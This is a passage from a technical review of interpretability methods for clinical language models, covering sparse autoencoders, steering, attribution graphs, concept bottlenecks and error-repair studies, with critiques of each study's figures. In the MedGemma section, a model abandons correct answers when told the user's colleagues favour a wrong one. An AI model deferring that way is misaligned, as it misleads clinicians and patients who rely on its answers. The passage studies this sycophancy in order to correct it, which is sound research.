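The features an autoencoder finds depend partly on its random starting point, not only on the activations it is trained on. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, trained autoencoders from three random starting points on the activations of a small model of patient records, in which each token is a coded event such as a lab result or a drug. Only 21% of the features recurred, counting two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. The paper cites 30% for language models.

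One of the team's features fired mainly on high troponin, a sign of heart damage, together with a high white blood cell count. It was the best single predictor of death. Another run might not have produced this feature, so it is not a discovery about the model. The team advises readers to treat individual features as illustrations.

Features can also split into several narrow variants of one concept, or absorb one another. Splitting could explain why four of the 21 features that MedGemma named with over 70% accuracy describe fluid around the right lung in slightly different words, although vague naming could also explain this. Absorption is more dangerous for a clinical reader. If an autoencoder has a general feature for infection and a specific one for sepsis, the general feature may not activate on a note about sepsis because the sepsis feature already covers the infection. Someone checking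 the general feature would then wrongly conclude that the model had missed the infection.

*Glyph* (2026), a system for finding patterns in clinical data, tries to counter splitting by requiring groups of features to work alone:

L = (1/|M|) Σ ‖h − ĥₘ‖², summed over the sizes m in a list M

Here ĥₘ is the reconstruction from only the first m features. Every reconstruction uses the earliest features, and some use few others, so training pushes the earliest features towards broad concepts and later ones towards details.

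*A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (2026) tries to make explanations stable by basing attribution scores on features that each have a single meaning. Vaidyanathan and colleagues mention it as a study of a specialised setting whose findings don't readily carry over to general-purpose models. Stability matters because a doctor can't use an explanation that changes whenever someone retrains the tool. But Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature can recur in every run and still be mislabelled.

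Turning activations into features also loses information. Sainsbury and colleagues predicted death from the features, from the full activations and from a plain count of the tokens in the record:

| AUROC for predicting death | Features | Full activations | Token counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours in intensive care | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| eICU, first 48 hours in intensive care | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
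| INSPECT outpatients, first year | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

On two of the three datasets, the features did worse than counting. They beat the full activations when the records ran to the end of the stay (0.997 against 0.975 on MIMIC-IV), but those records include events that nearly reveal the outcome, such as orders for comfort care.

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with an ordinary probe when the target is known, such as death. They consider autoencoders more useful for exploration, when researchers don't yet know what to look for or want one vocabulary for many questions.

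### Steering

To test whether a direction affects the output, an investigator can add it to the activations while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction, usually scaled to length 1, and α is the strength. A negative α pushes in the opposite direction. Researchers call this method steering.

To change particular features, an investigator can edit the list z into z′ and replace h with h′ = h + W_dec(z′ − z). Using the decoder's output instead would also discard everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the investigator couldn't tell whether the edit or the loss had changed the answer.

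Steering doesn't require an autoencoder. The simplest steering direction is a difference of means, which is the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. In a benchmark on controlling the language of a model's replies, which Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, the difference of means scored 84.5 and its autoencoder version scored 42.3. The two versions acted on different layers, so the autoencoder may not fully explain the gap.

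Successful steering also does not establish how a model reaches its answers without intervention. The survey describes an edit that changed a model's answer through a normally inactive component, which the model had not used on its own.

### Seventeen disease chapters in eleven models

Vaidyanathan and colleagues avoided the naming problem by using labels that hospitals already have. Professional coders assign diagnosis codes to each hospital stay, and the ICD-9 system groups these codes into 17 disease chapters, such as circulatory or digestive diseases. The team took discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV and kept only the main code for each, with at most 1,000 notes per chapter. The paper reports 8,617 notes in total, but its chapter counts add up to 9,217. The team used half the notes to find the directions and choose the settings, and the other half to test them.

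The models were five from the Qwen family and six from the Gemma family, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, including several medical versions. For each note, the team averaged the residual stream over all the tokens and ran the result through an existing autoencoder. A chapter's "concept center" is the direction

v_C = W_dec (z̄_C − z̄_other)

where z̄_C is the average list of feature strengths for notes in the chapter and z̄_other is the average for the rest.

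The best single feature for a chapter separated its notes from all others with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. A linear probe reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven. One feature can do nearly as well as a probe that uses the whole vector, but the autoencoder found nothing a probe would miss. On questions written by patients, the Qwen directions kept 45% to 86% of their advantage over guessing.

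To find out what the features respond to, the team took the ten best for each chapter and counted how many fired on other kinds of text. In Qwen, an average of 2.0 to 2.7 of the ten fired on a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction", at most 0.6 on notes from the neighbouring chapter, and almost none on sentences about sport or food. The neighbouring notes are the most useful comparison because they are just as long and just as medical, so the low count on them shows that the features don't merely detect hospital prose.

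A simpler reading of the main result is still possible, though. The summaries still contained their "Discharge Diagnosis" section, so a model could read the disease there instead of inferring it from the symptoms. The chapters are also very broad, with heart attacks and varicose veins both counted as circulatory diseases. Separating circulatory from digestive notes therefore doesn't show that a model represents any particular diagnosis, let alone the reasoning that leads to one.

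The team also trained a new autoencoder on one of the medical models and found that its chapter directions closely matched those from the old one, with an average cosine similarity of 0.835. This is compatible with the finding that different runs yield different features. Multiplied out, the formula for v_C is the average reconstruction for the chapter minus the average reconstruction for the other notes, so any two autoencoders that reconstruct well will give similar chapter directions, even if they share no individual features. The chapter directions may therefore be stable while the named features underneath them are not.

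### Pushing the answer towards a chapter

To test whether the directions affect decisions, the team asked each model to choose a note's chapter from 17 lettered options and added the correct chapter's direction at the last token. They tried every layer and a range of strengths, then measured how well the best setting worked on the test notes.

They planned four controls. They would rebuild the directions from shuffled chapter labels, push towards the wrong chapter, push in random directions of the same size, and push directly towards the answer letter. The last of these matters because a direction that simply made the letter "H" more likely would raise the score without involving any medical concept. The chapter directions turned out to be almost unrelated to the letters, and pushing towards the letter did not reproduce the effect. The paper gives no figures for the shuffled labels. The results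 against random directions, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Model | Probability of the correct letter before steering | Change with the chapter direction | Advantage over random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.6% | +6.9 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 46.5% | +5.2 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 42.2% | +6.9 | +9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.1% | +4.1 | +5.7 |
| II-Medical-8B | 11.1% | +7.8 | +6.4 |
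| Gemma-3-4B-pt | 9.9% | +0.6 | +4.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 44.3% | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| MedGemma-4B-it | 48.3% | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B-pt | 32.1% | +0.2 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 55.3% | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text-it | 49.6% | +1.9 | +2.5 |

The results are modest but consistent for the Qwen models and mostly tiny for the Gemma models. For MedGemma-4B and Gemma-3-27B-it, the chapter direction did no better than a random one. The team suspects that the MedGemma result reflects its autoencoder, which came from the parent model. For the two Gemma models marked "pt", the advantage in the last column exists mainly because random pushes lowered the probability by more than 3 points, while the chapter direction barely raised it. The claim that all eleven models use these directions is therefore too strong for the Gemma family.

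From the sense organs onwards, the printed prompt also mistakenly gives each chapter the code range of the next one. Circulatory diseases, for example, appear as 460–519, which are the respiratory codes in ICD-9. If the experiment used the prompt in this form, the chapter names and codes in the options conflicted, which could confuse a model that has learned the codes. Some of the effect of steering could then come from resolving that confusion.

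The Qwen results also bear on probes, because the chapter was almost equally easy to read at every depth but steering worked well only at some layers. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the difference between the weakest and strongest push was 28.3 points at the effective layers and 2.2 points at other layers where the chapter was just as easy to read. The team suggests that steering works best late in the network, where the model turns its internal results into an answer. But the best layers in the Gemma models were between 2 and 11, near the start.

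The autoencoder directions beat the plain difference of means in this study, unlike in the language benchmark. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the largest gain was 3.8 points with the autoencoder directions and 0.3 points with the difference of means. However, the much simpler method of telling a model in the prompt that it was a specialist in the right field raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 points across ten models, including the Gemma models on which steering did almost nothing.

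In a more realistic test, three models wrote their own diagnosis for 1,624 notes while the team pushed them towards the correct chapter throughout. The models named the correct chapter in 1.1 to 2.3 more notes per hundred. However, someone has to know the correct chapter beforehand, and pushing towards the wrong one made the answers worse. Vaidyanathan and colleagues reply that a hospital usually knows which department is asking. That is true, but the department is a bad guide for a patient whose chest pain turns out to come from the stomach. Liu's failure to correct wrong answers by steering, described earlier, is another reason for caution.

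### Two clinicians and 38 cases

The last part of the study tested whether the directions predict which answers clinicians prefer. Qwen3.5-27B answered questions about bones and joints, taken from the health conversation benchmark HealthBench, three times each: with no assigned role, as the right kind of specialist, and as the wrong kind. For each answer, the team measured how strongly the musculoskeletal direction was active while the model was writing, compared with the average of all 17 directions. Before seeing any ratings, they predicted that clinicians would prefer the answer with the higher value.

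A senior orthopaedic resident and a junior medical student compared the answers without knowing which was which. After three exclusions, 38 cases and 228 judgments remained, and 34 of the judgments were ties.

| Pairs of answers | Agreement with the prediction |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 55.7% |
| The half with the larger differences in activation | 66.0% |
| The quarter with the largest differences | 76.0% (38 of 50 judgments) |

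The figure for all pairs could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). The rise towards 76% is encouraging, and fixing the predictions beforehand makes it more credible. But both raters judged the same pairs of answers, so the 50 judgments cover far fewer than 50 pairs. The statistical test nevertheless treats the judgments as independent. For the senior rater alone, overall agreement was only 53.5%.

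The subject matter of the answers could also explain much of the result. The differences in activation were largest when one answer came from the wrong specialist. In one case of back pain, that answer focused on cancers and blood disorders. Such an answer will naturally activate the musculoskeletal direction less, and a clinician will like it less, but anyone could see the problem by reading the text. When comparing the answer with no role to the answer from the right specialist, where the subject stays the same, agreement was 48.4%, no better than chance. To show that the activations add information, researchers would need to compare them with a simple measure of how closely each answer stays on topic.

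The clinicians also preferred answers the model gave without a role to those it gave in the role of the right specialist, by 41 to 23, even though the same kind of role had improved accuracy on the multiple-choice task. In one case, the specialist answer included a full set of invented vital signs.

### Putting activations into words

Features come from a fixed list and still need names. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a method that skips both. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h and writes a short text about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only that text and has to produce the original vector. Training minimises

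L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where z is now the verbalizer's text and AR(z) is the vector that the reconstructor makes from it. The idea is that a text from which another model can rebuild the activation must contain much of the information in it.

Training that started directly from copies produced nonsense, so the team first trained both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be processing at a given point in a passage. The reconstructions then explained 30% to 40% of the variance, and further training raised this to between 60% and 80%.

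The method helped find a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Russian kept appearing in the verbalizer's texts well before the reply began, which led the team to search for and find faulty training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers. Editing the texts can also change the model's behaviour. When the team replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in a text about a half-finished poem and steered the model with the difference between the reconstructions from the two texts, the rhyme changed about half the time.

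But the texts often contain false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer produced the name of a specific source that was not in the passage. Statements were right more often when they described the general theme rather than details, and were more reliable when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

Good reconstruction can't prevent this, because training rewards any text that leads the reconstructor to the right vector, whether or not the text is true. Suppose a note describes crushing chest pain in a 58-year-old man, and the verbalizer writes about a woman who takes aspirin after a heart attack. If the reconstructor has learned that such texts go with notes about the heart, it will return a vector close to the original, and the wrong sex and invented aspirin will lower the score only slightly. The score also averages over the whole activation.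 The difference between "allergic to penicillin" and "not allergic to penicillin" may be a small part of the vector, so a text could state the wrong one and still score well.

The verbalizer is also a complete language model with its own medical knowledge. From a trace of chest pain in an activation, it might write "myocardial infarction" because that is a sensible guess, even if the model under study had not inferred it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer could describe things the activation doesn't contain. A linear probe or a sparse autoencoder has much less capacity to add information in this way.

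Their measurements support this concern. Deleting true statements from the texts hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so the score is slightly sensitive to truth, but the pattern was too noisy to check individual statements. Reconstruction improved throughout training, but the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat.

The team could check statements about the passage against the passage itself, but nobody can check statements about the model's internal state that way. The team's tests weren't medical. The method also uses about 500 tokens of text for each activation, which is too much computation to run on every token of a long patient record. If a verbalizer's output indicated that a model was taking a penicillin allergy into account, a hospital would still have to remove the allergy from the record and see whether the prescription changed.

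## Locating and correcting errors inside the model

An investigator who can read a concept inside a model still has to show that the concept affects the answer. An explanation is causal if it names an internal part of the model and correctly predicts how the output will change when someone alters that part. For example, if a "stroke" direction in the activations led a model to recommend a brain scan, removing that direction should make the recommendation less likely.

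Strong activity in part of a model does not show that the part caused a wrong answer, because something else may have caused both. In *CRAFT* (2026), a method for tracing failures in medical models that read both images and text, investigators therefore set an attention head's output to a chosen value to test whether the head affects the answer.

Producing a predicted change in a model's output is stronger evidence that an intervention works as intended than producing just any change. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), which isn't a medical paper, reports that skipping one component changed an agent's action in up to 29.2% of cases. Nobody had predicted which new action would result, so this shows only that damaging the model has effects. Copying in the internal state from a run that favoured another action gave better evidence, because it changed the action in 25.0%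 of pairs and produced the predicted action in 20.8%. Steering towards a chosen action worked in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph partially maps how features influence one another and the output on one prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. The model is closed, but the team could use its internals because they work at Anthropic.

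They first trained a cross-layer transcoder to replace the small networks that process each token's vector. It has 30 million features, few of them active at once, and unlike a sparse autoencoder, it imitates the computation that part of the model performs. For each prompt, the team then copied the real model's attention weights into the replacement and added "error nodes" to make up the difference between its activations and the real ones.

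With the attention weights fixed, one feature's direct influence on another is its strength times the weight of the connection between them. Suppose a pregnancy feature has strength 2 and connects to a preeclampsia feature with weight 0.6, while a high blood pressure feature has strength 1 and connects to it with weight 0.5. The pregnancy feature contributes 1.2 and the high blood pressure feature contributes 0.5, so the graph attributes more of the preeclampsia feature's activity to the pregnancy feature. Software then removes the features and connections that matter least to the output, and researchers group the remaining features by meaning.

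The result describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the team changes groups of features in the real model. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph ran from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When the team swapped the Texas features for California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". The graph also connected Dallas directly to Austin, so a memorised shortcut was working alongside the two-step route.

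### A diagnosis the prompt never named

In the team's main medical example, a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. Claude was asked for the one other symptom worth checking, and its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

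Features for preeclampsia were active even though the prompt doesn't contain the word. The pregnancy features contributed most to activating them, followed by the blood pressure features. The preeclampsia features in turn activated features for the further symptoms. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease were also active. When the team suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of those diseases.

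This is good evidence that the preeclampsia features affected the answer. Random damage might also have changed it, but would be unlikely to produce a symptom of the rival diagnosis. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) notes that if Claude had only been repeating medical phrases, the connections should have run straight from the words of the prompt to "visual disturbances". It argues that the graph can justify "local" trust, for this type of diagnosis in this type of case. Even that goes a little far for one textbook patient, because a woman with preeclampsia but a less typical history might activate quite different features.

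In another, less clear example, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, breathlessness on exertion and swollen ankles. Claude suggested asking about chest pain and said the answer would significantly change the diagnostic approach. In the graph, features for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) supported the question, but the listed symptoms contributed only weakly to those features. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude had considered chest pain as a way to distinguish this diagnosis from heart failure. The question is medically sensible, but the graph doesn't confirm the reason Claude gave.

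### What the graphs leave out

The team estimates that its graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the examples it published are successes. Even these graphs explain only a small fraction of what the model computes. Their error nodes have no interpretation, and an indirect effect in the replacement model may not exist in the real one. On some other prompts, interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which suggests that the graphs missed part of the mechanism.

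The largest gap is that the graphs take the attention weights as given, so they can't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. This makes them nearly useless for multiple-choice questions, the format of MedQA. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, give the example of a question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph showed that Claude answered "B" because it had attended to the letter B, but not how it determined that B was correct.

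They fill part of the gap by splitting each attention score, before softmax, into contributions from pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + bias and error terms

Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the strength and direction of a feature at the token doing the attending, bⱼ and vⱼ are the same for a feature at the token it attends to, and W combines the query and key weights. In the war question, the relevant heads attended more to tokens with "correct answer" features. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option shifted the model's choice. The method still doesn't automatically explain why other tokens received less attention. On a medical question, an investigator would also have to trace how the model marked an option as correct, because that is where the diagnosis happens. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* offers another way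 to explain attention, from a single run and without a replacement model.

Grouping features by hand is slow, but language models can now form the groups. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group features using their descriptions in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. It found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one. This makes it practical to draw thousands of graphs, but someone still has to test each proposed mechanism in the real model.

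### Where three triage models hold urgency

Locating an error may not require a full graph. An investigator might only want to know whether a model misreads a case or reads it correctly and then picks the wrong answer. One benchmark reported that models under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies when they had to choose from lettered options, and later work found that results for the same cases could differ when models answered in free text. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked for the source of this difference in three open models.

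The team used 60 short case descriptions (vignettes), each with four possible answers ranging from "monitor at home" to "go to emergency". The multiple-choice and free-text prompts contained the same case, but only the multiple-choice prompt ended with the options. The team trained probes on autoencoder features from one late layer to tell whether a case could warrant emergency care. One set used features from the text of the case, and another used features from only the last token before the answer.

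| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, multiple choice | 55.0% | 81.7% | 75.0% |
| Correct, free text | 71.7% | 71.7% | 68.3% |
| AUROC from the case, multiple choice | 0.954 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| AUROC from the case, free text | 0.962 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| AUROC at the last token, multiple choice | 0.871 | 0.836 | 0.525 |
| AUROC at the last token, free text | 0.879 | 0.796 | 0.485 |

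The format helped two models and hurt one, though the difference for Qwen could easily be due to chance. The team concludes that the strongest signs of this effect appear near where the models choose an answer, and that the models represent the case similarly in both formats.

The similarity was almost guaranteed, because the options came after the case and a generative model processes each token without access to later text. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge this and show that their medical features peak inside the case. But testing whether a format instruction changes how a model interprets a patient's case would require putting the instruction first and comparing the urgency probes again.

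The drop at the last token doesn't show where the format effect arises either, because it is about as large in free text. Qwen's urgency signal was at chance at that token in both formats, yet the model still got about 70% of the cases right. Later layers may retrieve the information from earlier tokens, or the autoencoder may have lost it, since its reconstruction error at that layer was about 34%. The comparison also favours the case text, where a probe can use each feature's peak value across many tokens.

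Other measurements at the last token are consistent with the team's explanation but don't establish a cause. In the multiple-choice format, the chosen medical features were inactive at that token. In the Gemma models, over 91% of the direct effect on the answer letters came from features that were most active on the added options. When the team removed or steered features linked to the format in the 4B model, at most 2 of 60 answers changed.

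In all 14 cases that the 4B model got right only in free text, it had chosen the option of seeing a doctor in a few weeks when the right answer was within 24 to 48 hours. The most useful test was reassigning the option letters, which raised its accuracy from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to the free-text figure. The original answer layout evidently caused much of this model's problem, and this could be found without access to its internals.

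### Models built around named concepts

Developers can also try to make a model's internal parts explainable from the start. A concept bottleneck model first turns an input into scores for named concepts, such as fever or low blood pressure, and then predicts only from those scores:

c = σ(W_c h + b_c)

diagnosis scores = W_d c + b_d

A clinician who sees a wrong score for fever can correct it and recompute the diagnosis. The explanation is therefore causal by design, provided the scores mean what their names suggest. They may not, because training can encode other useful information in a score, a problem known as concept leakage.

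The bottleneck can also discard too much information. In *ShifaMind*, Sved and Lu (2026) used 160 concepts to assign 50 common diagnosis codes to MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. A plain bottleneck had an average F1 of 0.164 over the codes. Their design reached 0.712, about the same as the best model without a concept layer (0.711).

The model gives each concept a vector of 768 numbers instead of one score. The diagnosis depends on the average of these vectors, and nothing in the training forces the "fever" vector to contain only information about fever. A separate part of the network calculates the concept scores that clinicians see, and the diagnosis doesn't use them. Changing the displayed fever score would therefore not change the diagnosis. The displayed scores may summarize the note well, but they aren't a causal explanation of the model's diagnosis.

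A bottleneck can also sit outside the language model. In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a LLaMA model extracts concepts from clinical notes, and a separate bottleneck uses them to diagnose acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. Clinicians can inspect the diagnostic step, but how LLaMA extracts the concepts remains unexplained.

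### Four attempts to recover missed hazards

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether knowing what a model represents helps to correct it. They gave two open models 400 patient messages and vignettes. Physicians had judged that 144 of these contained a hazard. Steerling-8B, which has a bottleneck of 33,732 medical concepts, detected 35% of the hazards. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 45%, although a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

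The team then intervened in four ways. In Steerling, they overrode the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 and set its top 20 hazard features to the levels typical of detected hazards. They also steered along the difference between the average activations for detected and missed hazards, in separate tests at layers 22 and 23. The paper presents these tests as two methods because the team chose the layers differently, but both use the same formula for the direction.

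| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to high but realistic values | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 22 direction, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
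| Qwen, layer 22 direction, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23 direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, layer 23 direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The Steerling figures cover only the vignettes that a physician wrote. Setting hazard concepts to zero should only have removed detections, but it also added 17, and setting random concepts to zero had much the same effect. Nearly all of Steerling's concept scores were below 0.01, so the model probably relies on other pathways. The layer 23 direction did best, but it left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. Basu and colleagues conclude that Qwen has near-perfect knowledge of the hazards and that current methods can't reliably turn that knowledge into action.

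### Did Qwen know about the hazards it missed?

The paper reports a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action, calculated by subtracting the model's sensitivity (the share of hazards it detected) from the probe's AUROC. The two measures aren't comparable, because sensitivity, unlike AUROC, depends on the model's threshold for classifying a case as urgent rather than routine.

The reported sensitivity was also too low. A program searched Qwen's answers for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed ones such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better list of phrases raised sensitivity to 72.9%, which leaves 39 missed hazards instead of 79. Basu and colleagues say the fault doesn't bias the intervention results, because it applied equally with and without steering. But they built the steering direction by comparing "detected" with "missed" cases, and in about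 half of the "missed" cases Qwen had apparently flagged the hazard in words the program didn't recognize. The direction may therefore partly encode how Qwen phrases its advice, in which case some of the corrections are only changes in wording.

The probe's score is also doubtful because the 200 physician-written vignettes contained 132 hazards, while the 200 real patient messages contained only 12. A probe that detected only the source, like the earlier one that detected the hospital, would have an AUROC of 0.83. The actual probe did better, so it detected more than the source. But it already scored 0.964 at the first layer, where the activations are still close to the individual words. Words such as "overdose" could separate many of the cases even if Qwen did not represent the danger to the patient. The study would need to report the AUROC within each source, though 12 hazards are too few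 for a precise figure on the real messages.

The autoencoder result is the weakest of all. The team trained 16,384 features on only 62,662 activations, fewer than four per feature. On average, 1,455 features were active for each token, compared with 100 in the autoencoder that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used for Qwen3. Such a network is barely sparse, and its features are unlikely to correspond to single concepts. Oddly, no detection changed, even when the team used random features or doubled the strength of the edit. The team suggests that information bypassed the edited layer through the residual stream, but they edited the residual stream itself, and every later layer reads from it. Later layers could have counteracted the edit, or the edit could have been tiny or failed to run. The team could have checked that the set-up worked by making a change certain to alter the answers, such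 as setting the whole vector to zero.

The better results for steering also need caution. The team calculated the steering direction from the same cases it used for testing, and doesn't report how steering affected the harmless cases. A direction that made Qwen recommend urgent care for everyone would also correct many missed hazards. At strength 10 the net gain was 15 hazards, and steering would add as many false alarms if it affected 7% of the 216 cases that Qwen had correctly cleared. A false alarm usually matters less than a missed emergency, but a triage service would need to know how steering changes the number of each.

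Strong steering still beat a random direction, so the direction does affect what Qwen writes, but none of these edits came close to correcting most errors. The study doesn't establish that Qwen recognised nearly every hazard and failed to act. A narrower version of this gap appears in written answers. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports that on 3.1% to 9.1% of cancer treatment questions, depending on the model, the reasoning named the correct next step but the final decision didn't follow it. In one common pattern, the model listed an acceptable treatment and then asked for more information, which a careful doctor would sometimes do.

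### When the benchmark is wrong

Bad scoring can create apparent errors that should not be fixed by changing the model. In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) examined the 63 of 1,273 MedQA questions that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, had got wrong, and traced each to the website it came from. Fourteen needed a figure that MedQA lacks, and twelve were ambiguous and had since been corrected on the website. These 26 questions were 41% of the apparent errors.

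In one of the ambiguous questions, a three-month-old has a heart murmur and the expected answer is a deletion on chromosome 22. The version now on the website adds that the baby has muscle spasms when someone takes her blood pressure, which is a sign of that condition. An investigator who steered o1 towards the original answer key would have been training it to guess. o1 flagged none of the 26 faulty questions, and the newer GPT-5.2 flagged six.

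Two reviewers sorted the other 37 errors by reading o1's written reasoning:

| Type of error | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Combining information | Stressing asbestos exposure over a long smoking history | 11 |
| Choosing treatment | Picking an antifungal drug that guidelines don't put first | 11 |
| Diagnosis | Not linking facial anomalies to the syndrome that causes them | 9 |
| Basic principles | Misunderstanding what a p-value assumes | 6 |

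This taxonomy is useful for deciding what to test next, but it describes the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused the answer.

The team then steered a different model, an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They found autoencoder features that activate around words typical of reasoning and strengthened those features. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 59.7% on MedQA and from 70.8% to 73.9% on PubMedQA. The rise on MedMCQA was smaller and statistically uncertain. Doubling the strength made the reasoning much longer without improving accuracy further.

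Some features seem to match the error types, for instance by helping the model focus on the important findings. But Liu, Liu and Wright acknowledge that they haven't shown that strengthening a feature corrects the matching type of error. The gain may also come simply from more reasoning. They found no correlation between length and accuracy across questions, but models tend to write more on harder questions, which could hide a benefit from longer reasoning. Comparing the steered model with one told to reason for longer would be a better test, as would strengthening random features.

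### MedGemma and the colleagues' opinion

To study how planted hints affect a model's internals, Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026), in *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, told MedGemma-27B that most of the user's colleagues believed a wrong option was correct. The model then switched to that option on 135 MedQA questions it had otherwise answered correctly. The paper describes the problem as models inventing medical rationales for a user's mistake, but its experiment allowed MedGemma to answer only with a single letter, so the results cover only its answers.

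Suppressing the few features that changed most when the hint was present corrected none of the answers. Subtracting the average difference between activations with and without the hint worked better, though it did almost nothing before layer 20. At layer 29 it corrected 21.9% of the answers, and the model kept 91.2% of its right answers to the same questions without the hint. The team then divided the cases into two groups by the geometry of their activations and used a separate direction for each. This corrected 29.2% of the answers but preserved only 73.0% of the right ones.

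All four percentages fit a total of 137 cases rather than 135. On that total, the single direction corrected 30 answers and spoiled 12, while the pair of directions corrected 40 and spoiled 37. The pair thus corrected 10 more answers but spoiled 25 more. Even the single direction's value depends on how common misleading hints are, since a hospital that left the steering on would risk spoiling answers to questions without such hints. The team didn't try the obvious alternative of telling MedGemma to ignore colleagues' opinions. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz warn that suppressing a doctor's input could override a correct clinical judgement.

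### From a location to a repair

Changing a model's weights may work better than steering it while it runs. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of internal units that cause errors in two eight-billion-parameter models. They collected questions a model had got wrong and had another model correct its answers. Keeping the weights fixed, they searched for units whose removal made the corrected answers more likely without harming answers that were already right. They refined the selection by letting the model write new answers and rewarding good ones, then retrained only the weights of the selected units.

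For medical questions, this meant 1.44% of the units, and accuracy on the repair set rose from 0% to 81%. The starting figure is 0% because the set contains only questions the model had failed; guessing among four options would get about 25%. A comparison with ordinary retraining is more informative. On a standard set of school maths problems, *RESCUE* raised accuracy from 80% to 91%, and ordinary retraining came within three points of that. Most of the improvement evidently came from training on corrected answers, and finding the right units added a little. Targeting those units may also have limited the damage to other abilities, since the repaired models kept an average of 99.4% of their performance on eight other benchmarks.

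How much it helps to locate a fault also depends on how concentrated the fault is. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) studied models that change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. In a Llama model, where the fault was mostly in a few layers, retraining layers 3 to 5 recovered only 11.3% of the failures and steering only 12.2%. Steering recovered 7.2% in a Qwen model and 5.2% in a Mistral one, where the faults were more spread out or entangled with other computations. Directly editing Qwen's weights made matters slightly worse and often produced garbled text.

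Locating an error is therefore most likely to help when it leads to a cause that someone can remove. Researchers traced Claude's Russian replies to faulty training examples and the 4B triage model's mistakes to the layout of the answer options. Developers can correct both without editing activations. When the search ends at a direction inside the network, steering with it has to correct errors in new cases, work better than both a random direction and a plain instruction in the prompt, and leave correct answers unchanged. None of the medical steering studies discussed here meets all of these conditions.

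A hospital that can't retrain its model could still use a probe as an alarm, as Basu and colleagues suggest. The probe would need to catch hazards the model misses among the hospital's own patients, without raising so many false alarms that staff start to ignore them.

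## Emergent behaviour as an obstacle to explanation

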